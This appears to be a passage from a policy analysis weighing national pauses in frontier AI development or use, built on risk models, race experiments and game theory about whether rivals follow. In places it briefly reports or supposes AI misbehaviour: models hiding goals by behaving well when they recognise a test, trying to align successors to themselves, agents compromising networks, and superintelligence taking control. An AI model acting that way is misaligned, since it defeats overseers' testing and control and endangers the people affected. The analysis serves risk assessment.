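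Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. That is the median from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, and he thinks it is slightly too low. The delay is so short because Anthropic's staff could still look for better algorithms and improve models they had already pretrained. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway.

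A wait can cause a delay longer than the wait itself if it slows research. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop later ones. If it did this throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI takes over more and more of AI research, Lifland expects that full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, by the same estimates.

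Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies the 14 days by six generations of models to get 84 days. His estimate is deliberately generous, since it assumes all progress stops during each wait, but he still considers 84 days hopelessly inadequate.

Even a complete halt in development delays progress by less than the length of the halt if the country keeps installing chips. In Gan's model of a leader and a follower, computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone uses it for research. A leader that stops for a year at the start of the takeoff therefore restarts with four times as much computing power, which doubles the speed of its research. Without the halt, it would finish the takeoff in 18 months. His equations imply that with the halt it finishes in about 23, a delay of only about five months. They also imply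 that the second half of the increase in capability, where he places three quarters of the danger, takes about two months instead of three.

Safety researchers still get the full twelve months. But governments and the public, who also need time to adapt, would get a shorter delay than they might expect, followed by faster change.

### What a year of safety research might achieve

Gan also uses this model to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a loss of control of AI. In the model, takeoff ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If the leader goes at full speed, its own development has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. The follower starts six months behind, races throughout, and builds up safety knowledge half as fast as the leader normally does.

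| What the leader does | Chance that either country causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% |
| Stops development for twelve months and gives all its computing power to customers | 71% |
| Keeps developing at full speed, but raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power at customers' expense | 57% |
| Stops development for twelve months and moves the freed computing power to safety research | 29% |

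In these simulations, more safety research without a halt does better than a halt without safety research. This weakens the case for the simplest kind of development suspension, in which companies may only serve customers, because it stops safety research too. The AI Futures Project intends that version only as a stopgap. It would like to let safety research continue, but inspectors would struggle to distinguish it from research that makes models more capable. Its best answer is to make companies publish what they do with the computing power set aside for safety research, so that any company using it to improve its models would have to share the results with competitors.

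The safety pause works so well because it raises safety research's share of the leader's computing power from 5% to 55%. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so this elevenfold increase produces safety knowledge only about 2.2 times as fast. Even so, a year of this work makes every later stage of development about 89% less hazardous than it would be without that year's knowledge.

However, Gan's inputs largely determine this result. He set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause with only the normal amount of safety work would cut the leader's risk from 75% to 40%. Both percentages and the 18-month takeoff come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which said it was highly uncertain about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard alignment is. The Project's 40% was also for a different policy, under which outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the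 government would cap it. All of Gan's inputs are illustrative. His simulations are useful for comparing ways to spend a year, but they are not evidence that a year of safety research would work.

The results also depend heavily on the inputs. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) tests a range of judgements about how much a pause helps, in which a year of ordinary safety research removes between about half and three quarters of the later danger. Gan finds that if the takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best-timed safety pause leaves a 49% risk instead of 29%. If the US also halved the rate at which the follower learns from its work, the pause could last about 15 months before the follower caught up, which would lower the risk to 18%.

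All these figures are for pauses in development. Gan doesn't simulate a use suspension, but his inputs suggest that adding one early in the takeoff would lower the risk only slightly, because the models left running during a year-long safety pause have only about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in that year. Most of the danger he models comes from later systems. He also leaves out gradual dependence on AI, the danger a use suspension can reduce most.

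### What happens when one country finishes

The low figure of 29% depends on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish the takeoff ends the danger from both countries, perhaps through some defensive intervention against the other's programme. He acknowledges that this is not a result of the model.

According to his *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the danger from a country's own AI might end at that point, because an AI that outperforms the best human experts and is still under control could help align its successors. But this wouldn't make a rival's AI safe. The leading country would have to persuade the rival to stop, give it a safer system, or disable its data centres. Disabling them could start a war, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high if countries use sabotage to hold back each other's AI.

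If the follower's programme instead runs to completion, most of the benefit disappears:

| What happens to the follower | Risk if both race | Risk if the leader takes a twelve-month safety pause |
|---|---|---|
| The first country to finish ends the danger from both | 80% | 29% |
| It runs to completion, building safety knowledge at half the leader's normal rate | 99% | 94% |
| It runs to completion, building safety knowledge at the leader's normal rate | 94% | 62% |
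| It runs to completion at the half rate, but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress | 94% | 47% |

Better safety research by the follower lowers the risk much more when the leader pauses than when the two countries race. In a race, it lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%, because neither country has much time to learn. When the leader pauses, the follower has less to copy and advances more slowly. This gives the follower's own researchers more time, which helps even if the follower adopts none of the leader's safety work.

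A company that is behind would probably adopt a cheap safety fix. A Chinese company, for example, has its own reasons to want models that obey it, so it would have little reason to refuse a published training method that added 1% to its costs. But some safety measures are expensive. The AI Futures Project mentions running extra AI systems to watch for misbehaviour, and not letting models reason at length in ways people can't read. A company trying to catch up might skip such measures, especially if it doubted the danger was real.

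### Rules that slow the leader near the end

In Gan's simulations, some ways of slowing domestic development lower the leader's risk but raise the total risk. He tests a monthly risk ceiling, which slows development just enough to keep the hazard below a limit and moves the freed computing power into safety research. He also tests a lag, which lets researchers use only models from some months earlier to help build new ones. If the follower is ignored, the ceiling lowers the leader's risk from 75% to 65%, and the lag lowers it to 68%. When the follower races, total risk rises from 80% to 97% under the ceiling and to 87% under the lag.

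Both rules slow the leader mostly late in the takeoff, when models are most capable and each month is most dangerous. The leader spends longer at that stage, and the follower has time to catch up, so two very dangerous programmes run side by side. The follower's chance of causing the catastrophe is 13% in a race, 36% under the lag and 47% under the ceiling. A rule that spreads the delay more evenly does better. If the leader uses 5% of its computing power for capability research and 25% for safety research throughout, the total risk is 41%.

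This perverse effect also depends on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes. The two rules delay that finish, so both countries remain dangerous for longer. If the follower instead runs to completion whatever the leader does, the risk is already 99% in a race, compared with 99% under the ceiling and 97% under the lag.

The AI Futures Project has argued for slowing down most late in AI development, because racing is riskier then and more capable AI could help with alignment and governance. That period could well be the most valuable for safety research. But a country without an agreement with its rivals may be unable to slow down then, because its lead could be nearly gone.

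### How much time safety needs

Estimates of the time needed range from a year or two to decades. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from today's models. In November he went further and wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He still called a pause or halt "infeasible and undesirable".

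Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, far longer than any lead the US has over China. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. Barnett and Scher think reaching enough confidence to resume development could take decades.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei offers little argument for his claim that careful companies can make AI safe. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but he considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for a race to superintelligence. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, says that nobody knows, even in theory, how to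 make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. If he is right, researchers might find a fix during a halt and still be unable to show that it worked.

Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and an example in Gan's (2026) *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows how much depends on the answer. A regulator wants to keep the risk of catastrophe near 1% a month throughout the takeoff. Without any protection, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. If a company used all its computing power for this, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole job about 17. The takeoff can last 30 months before a rival catches up, so there seems to be enough time. But if safety research were half as productive, the job would take more than 34 months, and the regulator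 would have to accept either more danger or the loss of the lead.

Amodei and Lifland disagree less than they seem to about the value of a single year. Amodei says that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, estimates that careful American pacing could cut the risk from 75% to about 40% without losing the lead to China. Lifland would still find 40% intolerable. That is reasonable, and a good reason to want more than a national halt, but a halt that achieved such a cut would still greatly reduce the risk.

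Time is another difficulty for Amodei, who thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A complete halt could provide two years only if the lead were 12 months and Chinese developers got about 80% of their progress from American work. But Amodei wants to slow down rather than stop, which would use up the lead less quickly. His September plan included global coordination. Lifland reads the November essay as relying on American measures alone, though Amodei doesn't say this outright.

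I think it is harder to tell whether partial progress on safety gives partial protection. Gan assumes it does, and that every month of research therefore makes later models somewhat safer. That seems plausible for problems such as poor monitoring or weak security. But perhaps only a complete solution to alignment would prevent a superintelligence from taking control. If that solution is ten years away, one year of research may barely reduce the risk of a takeover.

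A year could still be valuable if governments used it to arrange a longer halt. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose letting companies use only 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable. They estimate this would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to put a more durable policy in place.

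### What would count as a fix for a use suspension

A government that has switched AI off also needs to know what would make it safe to switch back on. Sometimes the developer could repair the model. For example, the AI Futures Project says that if a company catches its model trying to align its successor with itself instead of with people, the company should withdraw the model until good mitigations are in place.

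Some faults can be repaired quickly. After the June 2026 order, Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a classifier that blocked almost every attempt to use the technique Amazon's researchers had found. That fault was narrow, and testers could check the repair by trying the technique again. A hidden goal would be much harder to deal with, because the model might behave well whenever it recognised a test.

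Anthropic's repair also protected only its own service, although Anthropic said every other model it tested could write the same exploit. The halt lasted long enough to find a fix, but the fix didn't cover most of the models that could still write the exploit.

Researchers can't study or repair a model they aren't allowed to run, so a use suspension would need an exemption for controlled tests. The exemption would have to be narrow, because the models that hacked other organisations in July were internal.

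If nobody can repair the model, the organisations that depended on it could prepare a fallback. A hospital might use the halt to test whether its old scheduling software can still handle a full day's patients. Another company's AI product might not be a safe fallback, since it could be built on the same model and have the same flaw. A tested fallback doesn't make AI safer, but it makes the next shutdown less disruptive, so a government would have less reason to hesitate before ordering one.

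Rebuilding human capacity would probably take longest. Suppose a benefits office needs 5,000 caseworkers, has only 300 left, and can train 400 a month. Reaching full staffing would take almost a year. If the suspension ended after three months, the office would have 1,500 caseworkers, fewer than a third of what it needs. Sending the trainees home then would waste most of what the suspension had gained, but the office could keep training them after AI use resumed.

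A fallback or a trained workforce, unlike a new alignment method, makes a country safer even if nobody abroad adopts it. Both protect against failures in the country's own institutions, so Denmark could benefit from either without a lead in AI development.

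## How a suspension could leave the world less safe

Even if a suspension produced useful safety research, it could make a catastrophe more likely by creating more danger later or abroad than it removed. This could happen in several ways, most of which apply more to suspensions of development than to suspensions of use.

### Spending the lead too early

In May 2025, in comments under *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, Carl Shulman argued against an early American pause. He thinks American developers will most need time to stop and fix problems when AI reaches and passes human ability, so a country that pauses early mostly wastes its lead. He also argues that the US and Chinese governments could each stop their own companies from recklessly building AI that might overthrow the government, but would need to be much more convinced of the danger to do this with a rival close behind.

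Shulman compares an early pause to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. He supports treaties that reduce arsenals, and even one-sided cuts that leave a deterrent. The comparison makes a halt sound more final than it is, because NATO would need years to rebuild its arsenal, while a halted AI company would still have its models, chips and probably most of its staff.

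The leader could also regain some of its lost lead. In the earlier example from Gan's simple model, where the follower relies mostly on copying, 31% of the gap remains after a six-month halt. If the leader restarts at its old speed, the gap widens again because the follower has less to copy. The equations imply that the gap returns to 69% of its original size six months after the restart and 86% after a year. But a follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up during the halt and stay level afterwards. Shulman's objection is therefore strongest if Chinese companies need little American work, or if the most dangerous systems arrive soon after the restart.

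A forum user called Larks replied to Shulman that an American pause might also slow China by leaving it less to copy. Shulman saw some truth in this but still expected the gap between the two countries to shrink. He thought most of the slowdown in China would come early, when it mattered less.

The AI Futures Project replies that weak security can waste a lead too, so an early slowdown that gave companies time to improve security might preserve more of the lead for later. Some of its members think aggressive pacing would be clearly good today, while others think it would be neutral or weakly good. They all want it in place by roughly the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They also worry that if pacing waits until then, the government might change its mind, or people might still be arguing about whether AI had reached the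 milestone when it had already passed more dangerous ones.

Gan's work on risk ceilings casts some doubt on the idea that later months are worth much more. A month's pause adds safety knowledge that protects every later model, but it also exposes people to the current model for another month. At the start of an 18-month takeoff, pausing helps a lot because the current model is fairly safe and nearly all the danger comes later. After about month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research raises the risk, because the current model is already very dangerous and little of the takeoff remains for the new knowledge to make safer.

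Gan also tests assumptions that favour waiting. If safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff, and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time to begin a one-year pause moves from the first month to the tenth. Even then, waiting lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%. However, a halt today might come before the takeoff he models begins, and he represents the rival only as a fixed deadline.

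An early halt does more harm than good if the lead it uses up would have improved safety more later. For example, if a month of lead will be worth three times as much later as it is now, a six-month halt breaks even when it permanently reduces the lead by two months. A government can make a halt more likely to help by keeping it short, letting safety research continue and requiring better security before development restarts. Suspending only the use of AI doesn't use up the lead in this way, because companies can keep developing it.

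### Who would lead instead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the US and its allies must stay ahead of China. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic fears that powerful AI could replace them. Anthropic also considers Chinese developers less careful. By its count, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected a pause in November, one reason he gave was the danger of authoritarian states building AI first (quoted by Lifland).

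Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. Chinese companies compete with it for customers, and it wants the US government to restrict their access to chips and American models and to promote American AI abroad. The number of published tests is also weak evidence about safety, because a company can test a model without publishing the results. But some Chinese models resist misuse poorly, which also supports the argument.

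The argument combines the danger that an authoritarian government uses AI that works as intended with the danger that whoever builds the AI loses control of it. The first danger depends heavily on which country leads, but the second does only if some developers would be better than others at keeping control. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, an American one would be about as dangerous as a Chinese one.

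Larks, also commenting on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, suggested asking how good it would be if China credibly paused alone. Someone who thinks that would make the world safer should explain why an American pause wouldn't. They may have a good answer, such as China's weaker safeguards or its government, but then they object to letting China lead, not to one country pausing alone.

Arbel and Tokson think a temporary lead is worth much less than American officials assume, because AI competition has no end point. New weapons have usually spread to rivals, and Arbel and Tokson expect AI to spread faster. To make its advantage permanent, the leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into submission. Even very advanced AI might not be able to disable China's nuclear weapons, many of which aren't connected to networks. On this view, falling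 behind for several months would be a setback the US could recover from.

Arbel and Tokson's argument is weakest if AI can rapidly improve itself. A country six months ahead when this began might gain an advantage its rival could never overcome. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent this. They may be right, but nobody has observed such a process from start to finish. They also think building superintelligence before anyone can control it would be disastrous, whoever built it.

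A halt could increase the risk of catastrophe if it made China much more likely to build superintelligence first. Suppose that only the first country to build it can cause a catastrophe, with a chance of 30% if it is the US and 50% if it is China. Without a halt, the US has a 90% chance of being first and China has 10%, so the total risk is 32%. If a halt gave American researchers time to reduce the US risk from 30% to 20%, the total would fall only if China's chance of being first stayed below 40%. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the harm an authoritarian government could do with AI it controlled.

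The order could end the halt before China was likely to take the lead, which would require regular estimates of how far behind China was. Stricter chip controls would also help. Anthropic thinks that closing the gaps in those controls and stopping distillation could give the US a lead of 12 to 24 months. It presents that lead as a way to win, but a longer lead would also make a halt less risky.

American companies could also lose their position in foreign markets during a use suspension. Anthropic worries that cheap Chinese models and data centres could give Beijing influence over the countries that rely on them. Foreign customers who switched to Chinese services during a long halt might never come back.

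### Moving developers and chips abroad

*We're not ready*, a forum post about pausing AI, warned that if only some countries paused, many researchers would move abroad to continue their work. Those who left might be the least worried about safety, since more worried researchers would have more reason to support the halt. If so, the average researcher still doing this work would be less careful, even if most researchers stayed home and obeyed the order.

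Chinese developers have shown that a company can train its models in another country. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American export law allows this because it covers the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill. During a suspension, an American company could also rent servers abroad and have its engineers use them from California, unless the suspension order also covered work on foreign servers.

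Chips can also move abroad in large numbers. According to Anthropic, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China despite export controls. A halt that relied on companies leaving their chips in place would therefore need much better enforcement.

A company halted by the suspension could keep about 45% of its research speed by moving only a fifth of its computing power abroad, if research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes. If every such company did this, total risk would rise only if the relocated research were more than about 2.2 times as dangerous per unit of progress. That seems possible if the new host had no safety rules and the most careful staff had stayed behind.

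Finding that much computing power abroad would be difficult, at least in China. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate on Anthropic's behalf, called advanced chips and the tools to make them the most important controllable factor in whether China catches up. Anthropic has the same commercial interest here, but the gap in chip production is so large that it would limit relocation even if Anthropic exaggerated it somewhat.

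American policy could easily reduce that difference. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites projections that the US would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, but only 10 times as much if smuggling continued. Selling China advanced chips could reduce that to about twice as much. The essay argues that safety rules matter far less than chip exports because they would add only 1% or 2% to the cost of training. A full halt would set the US back far more than those rules would, but the government could offset part of the loss by enforcing its chip controls.

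There is less evidence about whether researchers would move abroad. Astral Codex Ten mentions that Meta offered individual researchers as much as $1 billion, which suggests foreign companies might pay a lot for a few key people. But an engineer who moves from one Californian company to another for more money might refuse to move to Beijing, especially during a short suspension that let people keep their jobs and work on safety.

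Britain or France would find it harder to keep developers from leaving, because those developers could move to the US and use its far larger supply of chips. The US has more control over where its companies could go, since many of the foreign data centres they might use depend on American chips. It could apply the order to a company's research anywhere in the world and block chip sales to data centres that hosted banned work.

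### Rivals who take more risks

A suspension that narrows the AI gap between two countries might make both less careful. Anthropic argues that when American and Chinese companies are nearly level, they will feel more pressure to release models without enough testing. Governments might also avoid regulating the companies for fear of falling behind.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online to test how competition affects risk-taking. Participants played in pairs, each running a company developing a technology. In each round they chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after each extra round. The player ahead at the end won a large prize, but a winner who had chosen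 Unsafe could lose all their earnings. The chance of losing them rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The finding about falling behind comes from a later exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%.

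This is weak evidence that falling behind makes people reckless. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). When the researchers left out each player's first choice, the increase in the odds fell to 27% and was no longer significant (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, the estimates suggest that players who were behind were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again.

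The opponent's last move was a better predictor. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after their opponent had done so, which would turn a 50% chance into about 65%.

Neither finding clearly supports the objection to a halt. If the US stopped, China would be less far behind, so the first finding suggests China might become more careful. The US might take more risks after restarting, but only if it had fallen behind. The second finding suggests an American halt could make the race less risky, because China would no longer be responding to risky American development.

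The game is also weak evidence of how governments would behave. The players were strangers competing for small sums, 44% of them from South Africa, and none could choose to stop developing. Choosing Unsafe put only the player's own earnings at risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm both countries and everyone else. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of these limits. Their experiment makes it plausible that competition affects how much risk people take, but it can't show how much less careful American or Chinese companies would become in a closer race.

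This effect would make a halt harmful only if companies cut their safety work enough to outweigh the benefit of what researchers had learned during the halt. The terms of the restart could make that more or less likely. The AI Futures Project suggests relaxing the limit on each company's risk if China speeds up. That would help the US stay ahead, but it would also lower safety standards when the race was closest. A government could instead let companies speed up while keeping the safety measures that take little time, such as secure storage of model parameters.

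### Unused computing power

Even if no rival catches up, progress could be dangerously fast when a halt ends. The AI Futures Project compares computing power to "dry tinder" when companies aren't using it to improve AI. Companies might use those chips to serve customers during a development suspension, but could switch them back to research as soon as it ended. *We're not ready* warned of the same problem if a ban covered only large training runs while algorithms kept improving and the supply of chips kept growing.

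Faster progress can be safer overall, because people spend less time exposed to each dangerous model. Gan tests this with a one-year pause in which researchers learn nothing about safety. A pause at the start of the takeoff still lowers the risk, from 75% to about 70%, because the extra chips that arrive during the pause let the company get through the later, more dangerous stages faster. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because people spend the year with a more dangerous model.

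This result depends on how speed affects danger. Gan assumes that doubling the speed of development doubles the danger each month, so a given improvement takes half as long and carries the same total danger. If doubling the speed quadrupled the monthly danger, the same improvement would be twice as dangerous. That could happen if companies no longer had time to notice problems in one model before building the next. Gan recognises that a fast restart could add risk in that case.

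Limiting how much computing power companies use after the pause would slow the restart. In Gan's model, computing power quadruples during a one-year pause, so a company that needed half of its computing power to maintain its original pace would need only one eighth afterward. It could use the rest for safety research or customers. If the company also moves its research computing to safety during the pause, the risk is 15%. The risk is 20% with a similar pause that begins six weeks later and ends without such a limit.

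But a controlled restart delays every later stage by the full year. Gan's comparison leaves out the rival's choices, and China could need only a year to catch up with the US. The government would have to choose between a slower restart and keeping more of its lead.

The problem would be smaller if companies bought fewer chips during the halt. Gan assumes that their computing power keeps growing at the same rate, but a company that expected a long halt might cancel its orders. The AI Futures Project worries less about a national halt than about an international one, which could last much longer.

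Suspending use has a different problem, because companies could immediately switch the chips that had served customers to research. In Gan's model, a company normally uses 45% of its computing power for customers and 50% for making its models more capable. If it used all 95% for research, progress would be almost 40% faster. The company would have much less revenue, so it probably couldn't afford this for long. Still, an order that stopped use but not development could bring more dangerous models sooner. A cap on the computing power used for research would prevent this.

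### How the halt ends

A halt with a fixed end date limits how much of its lead a country can lose, but it may end before researchers have solved any safety problems. A halt that lasts until AI is safe could outlast the lead. Lifland suggests pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the US could manage without losing. This plan requires the US government to recognise that the talks have failed while it still has a useful lead.

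The AI Futures Project recommends regularly testing American companies' most capable models, including those they use only internally, so that the government can adjust its limits. The government could run similar tests on Chinese models to estimate how much of the American lead was left, although it couldn't test models that China kept secret. The group also wants to try out the rules before an emergency, for example by requiring companies to use 5% to 20% of their computing power for safety research. This would give inspectors some practice before they had to enforce a full halt.

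A halt can also affect whether people accept another one. *We're not ready* warned that a pause might end because people thought its supporters had "cried wolf". If nothing terrible happened during the halt, voters could decide that it had been unnecessary, even if it had worked. The AI Futures Project expects an early pause to set a precedent and make later ones easier. Neither source offers much evidence for its prediction. A halt with a limited aim, such as securing the most capable models against theft within six months, would at least let people check whether it had succeeded.

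## Whether other countries would follow

A country that halts AI development alone has to restart before its lead runs out, but it could wait much longer if its rivals halted too. A halt in use would also be more effective if other countries joined, because displaced users couldn't switch to foreign services that those countries had shut down.

The first country to halt could persuade other governments by revealing evidence of danger, by showing that it will make a real sacrifice, or by removing their reason to race. These approaches work on different governments, and a halt designed around one approach can undermine another.

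### Three reasons to follow

Suppose an AI agent took over a hospital network, and the US shut down that class of agents and published the records of the incident. A government whose hospitals ran similar agents would learn something about its own risk, even if it distrusted the US, as long as its engineers could check the records. It would learn less if the fault looked specific to one American company.

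Evidence of AI's dangers doesn't always persuade other governments to slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents compromised Hugging Face in July. The incident was already public in September, when China's foreign ministry responded to talk of a slowdown by warning against "fear-mongering".

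A country that halts AI also loses money and some of its lead. A government that only wanted its rivals to slow down would be reluctant to accept those losses, so a halt gives rivals some evidence of its intentions. This evidence matters most to a rival that already accepts that AI is dangerous but suspects the halt is a trick.

The third route depends on why the rival is racing. If China builds advanced AI mainly because it fears what the US would do with a monopoly, an American halt gives it less to fear. If it wants economic growth or wants to lead, the halt gives it an opportunity. Giving up more of its lead makes the US signal more convincing, but it also makes carrying on more tempting for a rival that wants growth or leadership.

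### Signals that cost something

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd studied how rivals come to trust each other. He calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return a partner's cooperation than exploit it, and untrustworthy otherwise. In his theory, neither side can see which kind it faces, and talk doesn't help much because both kinds would say the same things. A trustworthy state can still reassure its rival with a gesture that an untrustworthy one would give up too much by copying. The gesture must also be small enough that a trustworthy state will risk it with a rival that might exploit it.

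Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted a treaty in 1987 that removed more Soviet missiles than American ones, withdrew from Afghanistan, and in December 1988 announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops. A Soviet leader planning to attack Western Europe would probably not have done all this, and Western governments gradually came to trust him.

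A halt can be much stronger evidence than a speech that Washington sincerely wants mutual restraint. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington is sincere. Suppose also that a sincere government would halt with a probability of 80%, and an insincere one with a probability of 10%. If Washington halts, Beijing should raise its estimate to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. Now suppose a sincere government would certainly give a speech in favour of slowing down, and an insincere one would give it 90% of the time. Hearing the speech should raise Beijing's estimate only from 30% to about 32%.

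Chinese commentators have treated the American calls for a slowdown much like that speech. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before it called in June for a slowdown or pause. In September, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) made the same complaint about several American companies, saying they were speeding up work on computing power and new models while their executives asked for restraint. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry analyst whom Qi interviewed, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wanted the others to.

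The Global Times is a state-backed newspaper and has its own reasons to criticize American companies, but the complaint is fair, though limited. Since then, Anthropic has delayed a training run by at least six weeks, and Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on 30 November that his company had slowed internal work "at a real competitive cost", according to Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. These sacrifices are small, and companies can't promise anything on behalf of the US government.

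Chip export controls would also complicate a US government's attempt to send a strong signal with a halt. Tighter controls lengthen the American lead, which makes a halt safer for the US, but they also make the halt look like a way to stay ahead. A US government that wanted dominance would gladly stop for six months if it could hold China back for twelve. The signal would be much clearer if the US also limited something it could use to dominate later, for example by capping the computing power its companies could use for research after the restart.

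The two kinds of suspension also differ as signals. Other countries can see that a use suspension is real because the services stop working and the companies lose revenue. But Chinese officials might conclude that the US was keeping its best models for itself, especially if internal development continued. A development suspension gives up what a rival cares about more, but it is nearly invisible from outside. Chatbots would keep working, and unless the US allowed inspections, Chinese officials would have to take its word that the laboratories had stopped development.

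### A follower that keeps racing

If the US halted and Chinese companies went on at full speed, restraint would not necessarily have failed, though most people would say it had. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows why, using a model of two firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to one. A safety threshold, roughly the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both firms' profits. The hazard never falls, and may rise, as that firm gets further above the threshold.

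In the restrained equilibrium, the leader holds back and the follower races until it catches up. Once they are level, both pause until safety has caught up with them, and from then on both advance at the speed of safety. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which neither firm gains by departing alone.)

The follower has good reasons to race at first. It earns less while it is behind, and its progress adds no danger in this model, because the danger depends only on the most capable firm's position. If the follower slowed down too, the leader would have to wait longer for it to catch up, which would make waiting less attractive. So a Chinese company that kept advancing after an American halt could be doing what the restrained equilibrium requires.

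A follower that intends to stop and one that intends never to stop behave the same way until they catch up, so the leader finds out which it faces only after giving up its lead. It is also optimistic to assume that a follower adds no danger. In Gan's model, the follower's systems can cause a catastrophe while it is still behind.

Whether restraint can survive at all depends on the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold worth as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. The results are:

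- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that start level at the threshold can't sustain restraint.
- If it lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and restraint are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The first cutoff compares both firms racing with both keeping to the speed of safety. When both race, each gains (1 − *g*)α in profit growth from its own extra progress and loses (1 − *g*)β to its rival's, so both do better by racing if the danger is smaller than (1 − *g*)(α − β). The second cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. By holding back, the firm would give up the full (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. If the danger is above this cutoff, even a leader with such a rival does better to spend some time at the speed of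 safety.

In one of the paper's examples, safety advances at half the firms' top speed, α is 2 and β is 1. The effective hazard is then 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. For two firms that start level at the threshold, holding back forever is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit and racing forever about 0.345, so both would prefer restraint. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing for good gets 0.340, slightly less than it would get by racing at once. In this middle range, the same two firms could end up in either equilibrium, depending on what each expects of the other. A costly signal could matter most here because it could change those expectations.

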